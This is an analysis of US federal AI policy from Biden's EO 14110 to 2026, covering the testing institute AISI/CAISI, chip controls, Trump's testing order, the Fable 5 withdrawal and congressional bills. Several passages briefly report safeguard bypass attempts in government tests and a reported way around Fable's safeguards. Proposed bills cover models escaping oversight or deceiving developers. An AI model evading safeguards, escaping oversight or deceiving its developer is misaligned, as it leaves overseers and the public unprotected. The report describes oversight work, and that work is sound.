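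Agencies made more visible progress on their own use of AI. Cameron Kerry of Brookings thought the order's most consequential product might be the White House budget office's March 2024 guidance, which required agencies to have safeguards wherever their AI systems could affect people's rights or safety. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 86 per cent of large agencies had filed the plans or statements the guidance required. Only 12 per cent of the agencies covered by a 2019 AI order had published the plans that order required. The two groups of agencies differ, but that does not explain such a large improvement.

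Binding rules on frontier AI did not get as far. The order also told the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but never finished it, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The White House's anniversary list did include finished rules on AI in health software and home valuations. So agencies could finish binding rules in this period, but they had not done so for the two frontier measures that mattered most to AI safety advocates.

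### AISI's agreements and tests

Raimondo announced AISI on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the Commerce Department created the institute using powers it already had, though many people assume that the order created it. The order gave AISI much of its work, including guidance on testing models. In July 2024 the institute published draft guidelines on how developers could prevent people from misusing their models.

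In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give AISI access to major new models before and after release. This allowed government scientists to run their own tests and compare the results with the company's account, whereas under the reporting duty officials only read what a company had written about its own tests.

By the end of October 2024, AISI had completed its first pre-release test of a model, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). AISI and its British counterpart published joint results for a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December. They tested both models' abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and also tried to get past Claude's safeguards against answering harmful requests.

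AISI ran only two tests in its first fourteen months, and both depended on the companies' consent. It could share its findings with a developer but could not make the developer act on them. xAI, which was about to release the first model known to exceed the order's threshold, had no testing agreement with AISI. Still, the tests showed that a government body could examine an unreleased model without delaying its launch for long or leaking its secrets, which companies had reason to doubt beforehand.

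### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed the first national security memorandum on AI, which made AISI the government's central body for testing advanced models and directed it to work with the defence and intelligence agencies. The White House called this AISI's "formal charter", although Congress had still not passed a law establishing the institute. Like an executive order, the memorandum was an instruction to agencies that a later president could withdraw.

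Mark MacCarthy of Brookings thought the memorandum was mainly meant to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, and criticised it for avoiding the question of weapons that kill without human control. But a framework issued with it banned some uses of AI by national security agencies, such as tracking people for exercising their right to free speech. It also gave those agencies 180 days to set up risk assessments for high-impact uses. That deadline fell in late April 2025, three months into the next presidential term.

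### How fast was it, compared with Congress?

The executive branch was much faster at the start. The Commerce Department announced AISI within two days of Biden's order and sent out its survey of developers within 88 days. Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models more than two and a half years after the order. When Trump signed his own AI testing order in June 2026, Senator Ted Cruz, a leading critic of Biden's order, said it was now "Congress's turn", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*.

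The executive branch's speed advantage shrank when officials tried to make lasting rules. The department proposed its rule for regular reporting more than ten months after the order, and had not finished it when Biden left office. Congress can sometimes pass a law in about that time. House members introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act in March 2020, and it became law as part of a defence bill less than ten months later. That law organised research and placed no duties on AI companies, so it was much easier to pass than a reporting requirement would have been. Still, the comparison suggests that the executive branch was faster mainly at producing measures that were easy to undo.

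### How much risk did the order reduce?

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy argues that EO 14110 would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, because a company could report a danger and release the model anyway. The order's text supports him, since it left the decision to release with the company.

Having to report dangers gives a company some reason to reduce them, because companies do not like to give officials written proof that their product is dangerous. But disclosure usually works best when customers, investors or journalists can see it, and these reports were confidential, so only officials could respond. They could decline to buy a model, warn its developer privately or ask the president for stronger powers. These responses would matter more to a company that wanted government contracts.

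The duty could also have discouraged companies from looking for dangers, because a company that ran no tests would have no bad results to report. The order reduced this incentive by naming the four dangers, which made a missing test obvious, and the largest developers had already promised to test their models. But self-reporting has a poor record even inside the government. Sorelle Friedler, also writing for Brookings, notes that under an earlier order the Justice Department listed only four uses of AI in 2023. None was facial recognition, although government auditors had found that the department used it extensively.

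Timing limited the order's effect even more than these weaknesses did. The reporting requirement ended on 20 January 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. General-purpose models began to pass the threshold soon afterward. For about a year, the government had collected plans, cluster locations and test results mostly for models below the threshold. This probably did little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe in that period. Reporting would have been more useful in 2026, when there were many more models to report and their capabilities were more dangerous.

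The other reply to Green-Lowe is that the order normalized the idea of government overseeing AI training as well as finished products. The best evidence is that other lawmakers copied its wording. California's frontier AI law of 2025 used the same threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The European Union's AI Act also has a computing threshold, at 10²⁵, but European lawmakers were already well into writing that law when the order was issued in October 2023, so the order deserves less credit there.

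The idea became familiar in Washington but did not gain acceptance. A few weeks after the signing, opening remarks at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing called the reporting duty a use of "extraordinary emergency powers". By mid-2024, Stanford HAI was listing resistance from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress among the obstacles to carrying it out.

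## What was undone in 2025, what survived, and what has returned?

President Trump revoked EO 14110 in an order that also cancelled many of Biden's other measures. The order left in place the national security memorandum, the chip controls and AISI. Trump also kept two orders on data centres and cybersecurity that Biden had signed earlier that month, as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Frazier suggested that Trump kept the data-centre order because he wanted the AI industry to grow.

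Measures with the same legal form then had different outcomes. A president can withdraw a memorandum as easily as an executive order, but Biden's memorandum lasted more than sixteen months into Trump's term. The Commerce Department kept one set of chip rules and stopped enforcing another.

| Measure | Fate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EO 14110 | Revoked | Trump cancelled it on 20 January 2025 |
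| Duty to report on frontier models | Revoked | It ended with the order |
| Proposed quarterly reporting rule | Never finished | A freeze on new regulations stopped it |
| Guidance on federal use of AI | Rewritten | The White House budget office issued a replacement |
| National security memorandum | Kept, then rewritten | Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 |
| 2022 chip controls | Kept | Officials have varied how strictly they apply them |
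| January 2025 "diffusion" rule | Dropped in practice | Commerce stopped enforcing it in May 2025 |
| AISI | Renamed | It became CAISI in June 2025 |
| AISI's testing agreements | Kept | CAISI renegotiated them and added three companies |
| White House backing for tests before release | Revived | Trump ordered a voluntary framework in June 2026 |

### The reporting duty and other unfinished work

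On his first day Trump also froze new regulations, so agencies could not propose or finish rules until his appointees had reviewed them. On 23 January he signed EO 14179, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or revoke whatever did not "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

Americans for Responsible Innovation divided the work under Biden's order into finished projects, guidelines, programmes and regulations, and expected the finished projects to be the most likely to survive. NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, for example, was already public and needed nothing more from the White House.

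The reporting duty was much more vulnerable because the rule that would have made it permanent was still a proposal. ARI thought the rule was unlikely to survive in its existing form because some Republicans in Congress had attacked the use of the Defense Production Act to collect this information. The freeze also stopped the proposed rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies. No federal rule has since required developers to report that they are training a frontier model.

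At least one programme lasted longer. EO 14110 had set up a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, data and models. Although the order was revoked, ARI expected existing projects to continue until the pilot's planned end in January 2026. That month, the Republican-controlled House Science Committee (2026) was still describing the pilot's work in a paper prepared for a hearing.

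### Federal use of AI and the national security memorandum

The budget office had issued two sets of guidance under Biden, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. Trump gave the office 60 days to revise them. ARI expected substantial changes because the first set restricted "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, a framing the new administration disliked.

Trump's officials wrote the current guidance, memorandum M-25-21, but it still contains requirements for how agencies govern their AI. In June 2026 Trump told national security officials to keep their own policy as consistent with such requirements as was appropriate.

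That instruction appears in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024. By then, Biden's memorandum had been in force under Trump for longer than EO 14110 lasted in total. It is unclear how closely agencies followed Biden's memorandum during that time.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the new memorandum supports constitutional rights only in words. The memorandum still keeps some safeguards. Agencies must test AI systems for reliability and make sure people can control them, and they may not use AI for unlawful surveillance.

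The new memorandum was a clear loss for the testing institute, which Biden's version had put at the centre of the government's work on advanced models. NSPM-11 mentions neither CAISI nor NIST, and it is not addressed to the commerce secretary. It gave the job of writing standard tests for national security to the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking.

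### Two sets of chip controls

Biden's officials published the "diffusion" rule on 15 January 2025, five days before he left office. It went much further than the 2022 controls on China, requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier routes for some countries and data centres. It also put the unpublished weights of some AI models under export control for the first time.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to meet the main requirements of Biden's rule on AI chip exports. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a regulation to rescind it formally, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. The department sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) records that it withdrew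 the draft on 13 March. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements inside the administration (Freifeld, 2026). People who knew the draft thought it looked burdensome, which was also the department's criticism of Biden's rule.

The 2022 controls on chip exports remain in place, but how much the government restricts sales depends on who holds office. Exporters still need permission for many sales, so Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, overstated the change when she wrote that Trump had "lifted export controls on AI chips". Under Trump, the Department of Commerce authorised exports of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to one company in the United Arab Emirates and another in Saudi Arabia, which it would not have needed to do if the controls had gone. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions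 remain* describes policy over the past five years, particularly towards China, as having swung from one extreme to the other.

### Did AISI depend on Biden's order?

Sources disagree about AISI's origin. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute under a headline that began "At the Direction of President Biden", and said it would support the department's duties under EO 14110. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* repeated this when Raimondo named the first director. In ARI's account, however, the department set up the institute using powers it already had.

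NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), an official notice of 2 November 2023, invited companies, universities and other groups to work with the institute. The notice describes the project as serving the "priorities and taskings" in Biden's executive order, EO 14110, but cites only statutes, not the order, as its legal authority. One lets federal laboratories sign research agreements with outside organisations. Another, from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, covers NIST's work on AI standards.

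The notice concerns the institute's consortium, not the institute itself. But the two did closely related work inside the same agency, and neither needed a power that only the order could give. ARI is therefore right about the law, though the department's announcements correctly describe the purpose. Revoking the order removed the tasks it had given AISI, but NIST kept its power to do similar work.

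The consortium's later history supports this. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and based it on the same 2020 Act, along with Trump's EO 14179 and his July 2025 AI Action Plan (NIST, 2026). Existing members did not have to reapply.

Older legal powers made AISI's survival possible but can't fully explain it, because the reporting duty also rested on an older statute, the Defense Production Act, and it disappeared. AISI already had staff and working relationships with companies, so officials would have had to decide to close it, whereas the reporting duty needed a new decision to continue. AISI also had allies. More than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, had joined a campaign to write it into law. Companies could support AISI more easily than a compulsory survey because it tested models only with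 their makers' consent. Before Trump took office, Republican Senator Mike Rounds also praised the efficiency of NIST's technical services in Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*.

### From AISI to CAISI

The institute survived, though this looked doubtful at first. In February 2025 Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and Fortune (2025) judged that the institute was "effectively done for". But Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined under Biden, was still head of AI safety there in July 2026. In Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, two sources said the institute was testing frontier models as it always had. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so the outlet is not neutral on this subject,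 but it was also very critical of how little influence the institute had.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the name change on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations". The tasks it then listed for CAISI were more familiar: signing voluntary agreements with developers, writing guidelines, and testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

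CAISI's new tasks were to compare American AI with that of rival countries, look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in rivals' models, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. In ARI's response, its president, Brad Carson, welcomed the announcement as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name.

Carson was mostly right about testing, but the consortium's overall purpose narrowed. In 2023 its aim was to develop measurements that would promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The 2026 notice keeps most of that wording but refers only to promoting "the development and use of AI". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from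 attack. For advocates mainly worried about people losing control of advanced AI, that was a loss, even though the same office was still testing models.

### How Mythos changed the administration's position

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". By May 2026 the same administration was discussing a formal government review of new models, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described.

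The main cause was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, while the NSA was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. Sacks, the strongest opponent of regulation on the White House staff, had also left his post in March.

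CAISI already had a way to test such models. Its agreements of 5 May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI built on AISI's earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards so testers can see what the underlying model can do. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That total includes tests after release, so it is not directly comparable with the two pre-release tests AISI completed before 2025.

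The institute's leadership was much less stable than its testing. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, then replaced him within days. A department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had simply decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork. But MeriTalk's *CAISI director Chris Fall stepping down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

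The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July, and NIST's director then took charge temporarily. Transformer also reports that the department removed details of the new testing agreements from its website in May, and that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

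On 21 May 2026, the White House called off the signing ceremony for an order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before Trump was due to sign it. Some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that Sacks, who no longer held his White House post, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him of industry fears that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and give China the lead. Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

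The draft placed few demands on companies and ruled out compulsory licensing. A developer could ask whether a new model was powerful enough to need special care, and could then let the government examine it for up to 90 days before release. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's political movement had pressed him to do more, calling for mandatory tests of advanced models.

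Trump signed an almost identical order on 2 June. The main change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. EO 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of what they can do in cyberattack and defence, while NIST has a consultative role.

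Trump's order revived the idea of government testing, but Biden's order made reporting compulsory above a public threshold, whereas Trump's threshold is secret and participation is voluntary. The new threshold also depends only on cyber abilities, so the framework would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order provided no new funding and left officials to define which models it covers.

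However, the new order is better designed in one respect. The NSA's tests would measure a dangerous ability directly, while computing power is only a rough guide to danger. NYU Stern argues that this makes the new order a "sturdier foundation for model review" than Biden's.

### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., it sent Anthropic a letter demanding that the company cut off every foreign national from two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with added safeguards for public use. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone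 that evening.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) identifies the probable legal basis as the 2018 export-control statute, which also supports the chip controls. It lets the department notify a single company by letter that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public comment. Officials had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model. EO 14409 did not prevent this, because its promise not to create a licensing system applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and the department's export powers come from Congress.

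The power did not fit the case well, because the model's weights stay on American servers when people use Fable over the internet, and it is far from clear that this counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog expresses doubt that the department could have controlled the models as listed items, because the relevant category was created under Biden. It came from the diffusion rule, which Trump's officials had stopped enforcing thirteen months earlier.

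Sacks and Anthropic also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could allow the model to be used as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

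Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court over limits on the military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter. These facts make it hard to accept that the risk was the only consideration, though they do not prove that the motive was revenge. The department later eased its block, and both models were available again on 1 July.

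On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center, which is close to the Democrats, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), both concluded that a programme the White House called voluntary was working as a system of compulsory approval.

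Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials finished the framework on 3 August but did not publish it or say how they would test models or when companies would start using it. In September, the White House agreed to give documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them. Around the start of November, the White House declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

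### Did the work before 2025 pay off?

These events can be read as favouring the advocates who worked through the executive branch. When a dangerous model appeared, the White House acted within weeks, and it already had an office with skilled staff, tested methods and signed agreements. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank, used CAISI's record since 2024 to argue that the government could check models without coercing companies. Because a working programme already existed, voluntary testing was an easy option for people who would never have supported Biden's order.

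AISI's history gives a rough idea of how much time this head start saved. The institute completed its first test of an unreleased model about a year after it was announced. If Trump had closed it in early 2025 and officials had started again after Mythos, they would not have had a first result until 2027 at a similar pace. The head start probably saved less time than that, because the NSA has its own technical experts and Britain's AI Security Institute could have helped.

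But readiness did not give CAISI much influence. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the withdrawal, but Transformer concludes that its findings had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among Sacks, Lutnick, several business leaders, the White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary. CAISI also had only about $15 million to spend in 2026, while its British counterpart had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Some of CAISI's findings may be secret, so this comparison could be unfair.

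Advocates also don't deserve credit for the administration's change of mind. Mythos's capabilities alarmed security officials, who would probably have wanted some way to examine the model even if AISI had never existed. The earlier work affected how quickly they could examine it, and perhaps led them to begin with voluntary tests.

The other reading, which has strong evidence behind it, is that federal policy still depends on one person's choices. A phone call from someone outside the White House staff stopped an order that officials had spent weeks preparing, and Trump signed nearly the same text twelve days later. One company lost its two best models overnight under an unpublished standard. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes this as the administration's usual way of governing, through broad discretion that avoids ordinary procedures.

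One advantage of discretion is speed. In June 2026 the government took a frontier model out of use within hours, which nothing in EO 14110 would have allowed. That speed was valuable if Sacks's account of the danger was correct, because a slower process with hearings and appeals could have left a cyberweapon available for weeks. But if Anthropic's account was correct, acting so fast harmed its customers for little benefit. Outsiders cannot tell which account is correct because the government has not released its evidence.

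The two readings are compatible, because one concerns the government's ability to test models and the other concerns who decides what to do with the results. Work before 2025 improved the government's ability to test but did little about who decides. Some companies had welcomed Trump's light regulation, but by late June some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Bills to write CAISI into law were before Congress by then, and Frazier and Rozenshtein had already argued that only Congress could make AI policy stable.

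## Could Congress have acted instead?

In 2024 Congress came fairly close to writing AISI into law, but it never came close to regulating the companies that build frontier models. So if advocates had put more effort into Congress, they could have hoped for a law that did much less than EO 14110 but might have lasted longer.

### Eight months of forums

In the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans the House, so any AI law needed support from both parties. In September 2023, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, started the Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings where executives, researchers and campaigners briefed senators. AI safety advocates took part, including staff of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

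In May 2024 Schumer's group of four senators, two from each party, published a roadmap for AI policy. According to Axios, they preferred individual bills to one large package and wanted $32 billion a year for non-defence work on AI. They left the bills to the committees, and the Senate Commerce Committee rescheduled its session on them several times. It voted at the end of July, when that Congress had five months left and an election to get through.

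The forums gave senators time to learn about AI, but Axios reports that the mood in Congress shifted over this period from urgency about regulation to a hands-off approach. Biden signed EO 14110 within seven weeks of the first forum.

### What the two bills would have given AISI

In April 2024, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178; U.S. Senate, 2024) with Todd Young, a Republican. The original text would have given AISI a director who reported to the head of NIST and could hire staff and sign agreements. It would also have raised the number of technical experts NIST could appoint under special pay rules from 15 to 30. The committee later replaced the whole text.

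Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, who led the House AI task force, sponsored the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497). *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?* (Tsalidis and Klein, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, compares it with the amended Senate bill.

| | Senate bill, as amended | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
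| Head | Not specified | The head of NIST, or someone that official chose |
| Deadline for setting it up | 90 days | None |
| Mission | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways to assess AI | Improve the measurement of AI reliability, security and safety, and develop voluntary standards |
| Reports to Congress | One, on a programme of test facilities | Yearly from 2026, on its budget, goals and priorities |

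Either bill would have made the institute harder to abolish but not much more powerful. Neither required developers to report, test or delay a model, and companies would still have decided whether to hand over their models. Tsalidis and Klein thought that this reliance on voluntary cooperation would probably hold back both versions. They also worried that the bills described testing so indirectly that the institute might write advice about tests without running any.

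Some senators wanted to go further. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing advanced AI. Very late in the session, another group, including Angus King and Maggie Hassan, introduced the U.S. Senate bill *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, which would have created the office in the Commerce Department. Neither proposal came as close to passing as the AISI bills did.

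### Two letters and a committee vote

On 29 July 2024, two days before the Senate committee voted, a coalition of more than 45 organisations asked the leaders of the two committees responsible to put AISI on a statutory basis. The organisers were ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). Their main argument was that voluntary standards, written jointly by experts from industry and government, would make it less risky for businesses to adopt AI.

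The committee approved the bill by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. Its sponsors included two more Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker. In the same session, the committee approved seven other AI bills, including one on research and accountability from Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, objected that the bill "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials" and by people from large technology companies, according to MeriTalk. He also disliked NIST's guidance on generative AI, which listed misinformation, environmental damage and social bias among the risks. One of his amendments would have replaced the bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and anything similar. Axios reports that no other senator supported it. But the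 committee accepted another Cruz amendment, which required the White House science office to tell agencies that their AI policies should not describe one race or sex as inherently superior, or the United States as fundamentally racist or sexist.

By 21 October, the House Science Committee had also approved its bill. That day, a larger coalition wrote to the four party leaders in Congress. The letter, published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), had 66 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Intel and Lockheed Martin, which had all joined since July. The signatories asked the two chambers to agree on a final bill before the end of the year, with money for research and for testing models before release. The Center for AI Policy organised a separate letter from twelve organisations with a similar deadline.

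### How the lame-duck attempt failed

Trump won the election two weeks later. The bill's sponsors still thought they could pass it in the lame-duck session, when the outgoing Congress meets after an election. Their best chance was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence law to which Congress often attaches unrelated bills.

Republicans were the most optimistic, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Obernolte was "highly confident" that at least part of the bill would advance, while Lieu saw only "a reasonable shot". Republican Senator Mike Rounds, who had just added his name to the Senate bill, argued that federal agencies could not all afford to hire their own AI experts, so it made sense to keep the experts at NIST.

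Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House task force, was more doubtful. He said Republicans did not want to support anything that might cost money or look like regulation. Of the legislation, he said, "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise." AISI was then running on $10 million that Congress had provided in March, and neither bill came with dedicated funding.

Congress passed the NDAA on 18 December without the AISI bill. *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*, an analysis by the law firm Mintz, found that the act's AI measures mostly directed defence agencies to run pilot programmes and adopt the technology. The measure closest to a safety provision directed a Pentagon council to identify models that would threaten national security if an adversary obtained them. Also on 18 December, Cantwell formally sent S. 4178 to the full Senate, more than four months after her committee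 had approved it. Both AISI bills died when the new Congress met in January.

Schumer blamed Senate Republicans, saying that he and Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had agreed to pass AI legislation by the end of the year but that Republican senators walked away after the election. This is only Schumer's side, but Axios separately reports that a few Republicans, including Cruz, kept several AI bills out of must-pass legislation. A small group can do this because the people negotiating the NDAA normally add an unrelated bill only if the senior members of both parties on the relevant committee agree. For the AISI legislation, one of those members was Cruz, who was about to become the committee's chairman.

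### Was the link to Biden's order the problem?

Cruz regarded the AISI bill and others like it as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. The bill's legal link to Biden's executive order was weaker than its political one, since the Commerce Department had set up AISI under powers that predated the order, and the bill left out the order's reporting requirement. But MeriTalk and NOTUS both reported that the order had created the institute, and many members of Congress probably believed the same.

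Young responded to the objection by offering to rename the bill. He told Axios in December that he was "happy to call it something else" and that nobody had made a substantive objection to it. A new name alone would probably not have been enough, because the House version had already dropped the words "Safety Institute" and still failed.

Republicans also had a reason to wait because from January they would control both chambers and the White House, and could write their own version of anything they were willing to accept in December. A bill unrelated to Biden's order could easily have stalled for the same reason.

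Later events weakly suggest that the connection with Biden was not the main obstacle, because the bill did not move quickly once that connection was gone. Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, and a year later the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described it as a body that Lutnick had created. Yet Young, who had planned to reintroduce his bill in 2025, did not do so until February 2026. The new version, described in Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, would authorise CAISI to develop voluntary standards and tests with industry.

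On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for another Obernolte bill, which would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only caps what Congress can later decide to spend, but the 2024 bills had not authorised any money. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

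The unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same committee had approved Obernolte's 2024 bill. Codifying the institute has been popular in committee under both presidents, but getting a bill past that stage is harder. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

Biden's order explains Cruz's opposition better than it explains Congress's record as a whole. By September 2026 Cruz was helping Thune, now the Senate majority leader, and Klobuchar with a new AI bill, which suggests he did not object to all AI legislation. But Congress has had almost two years to write a bill unconnected to Biden and has not passed one.

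### The larger bills of 2026

Codifying CAISI has also become part of a more difficult bargain. In June 2026 Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would codify CAISI and, unlike the 2024 bills, also regulate developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with revenue above $500 million a year would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes human oversight while the company is using it internally. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

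In exchange, the draft would block state laws on AI development for three years. This lost the draft the support of groups that had wanted AISI in law. ARI had helped to organise the 2024 coalition, but its president, Brad Carson, called the block on state laws a "generational mistake", and it ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts urging her to drop it. Supporters of the narrow 2024 bill had not had to give up anything in return.

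Obernolte and Trahan then put the rules for developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the rules, receive incident reports and license independent auditors. Companies would have to report incidents such as stolen model weights, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI companies, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that the new bill was the strongest AI safety proposal so far, partly because it blocked fewer state laws.

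Even this bill leaves a lot to the commerce secretary. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the new official's post appears in a single line among the definitions, and that the secretary would fill it. A secretary who opposed the law could appoint someone with little interest in enforcing it, although the duties on companies would remain until Congress repealed them.

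| Bill | What it would do | Furthest stage known |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (2024) | Codify AISI | Senate committee approved it in July 2024; died in January 2025 |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (2024) | Codify a similar centre | House committee approved it in 2024; died in January 2025 |
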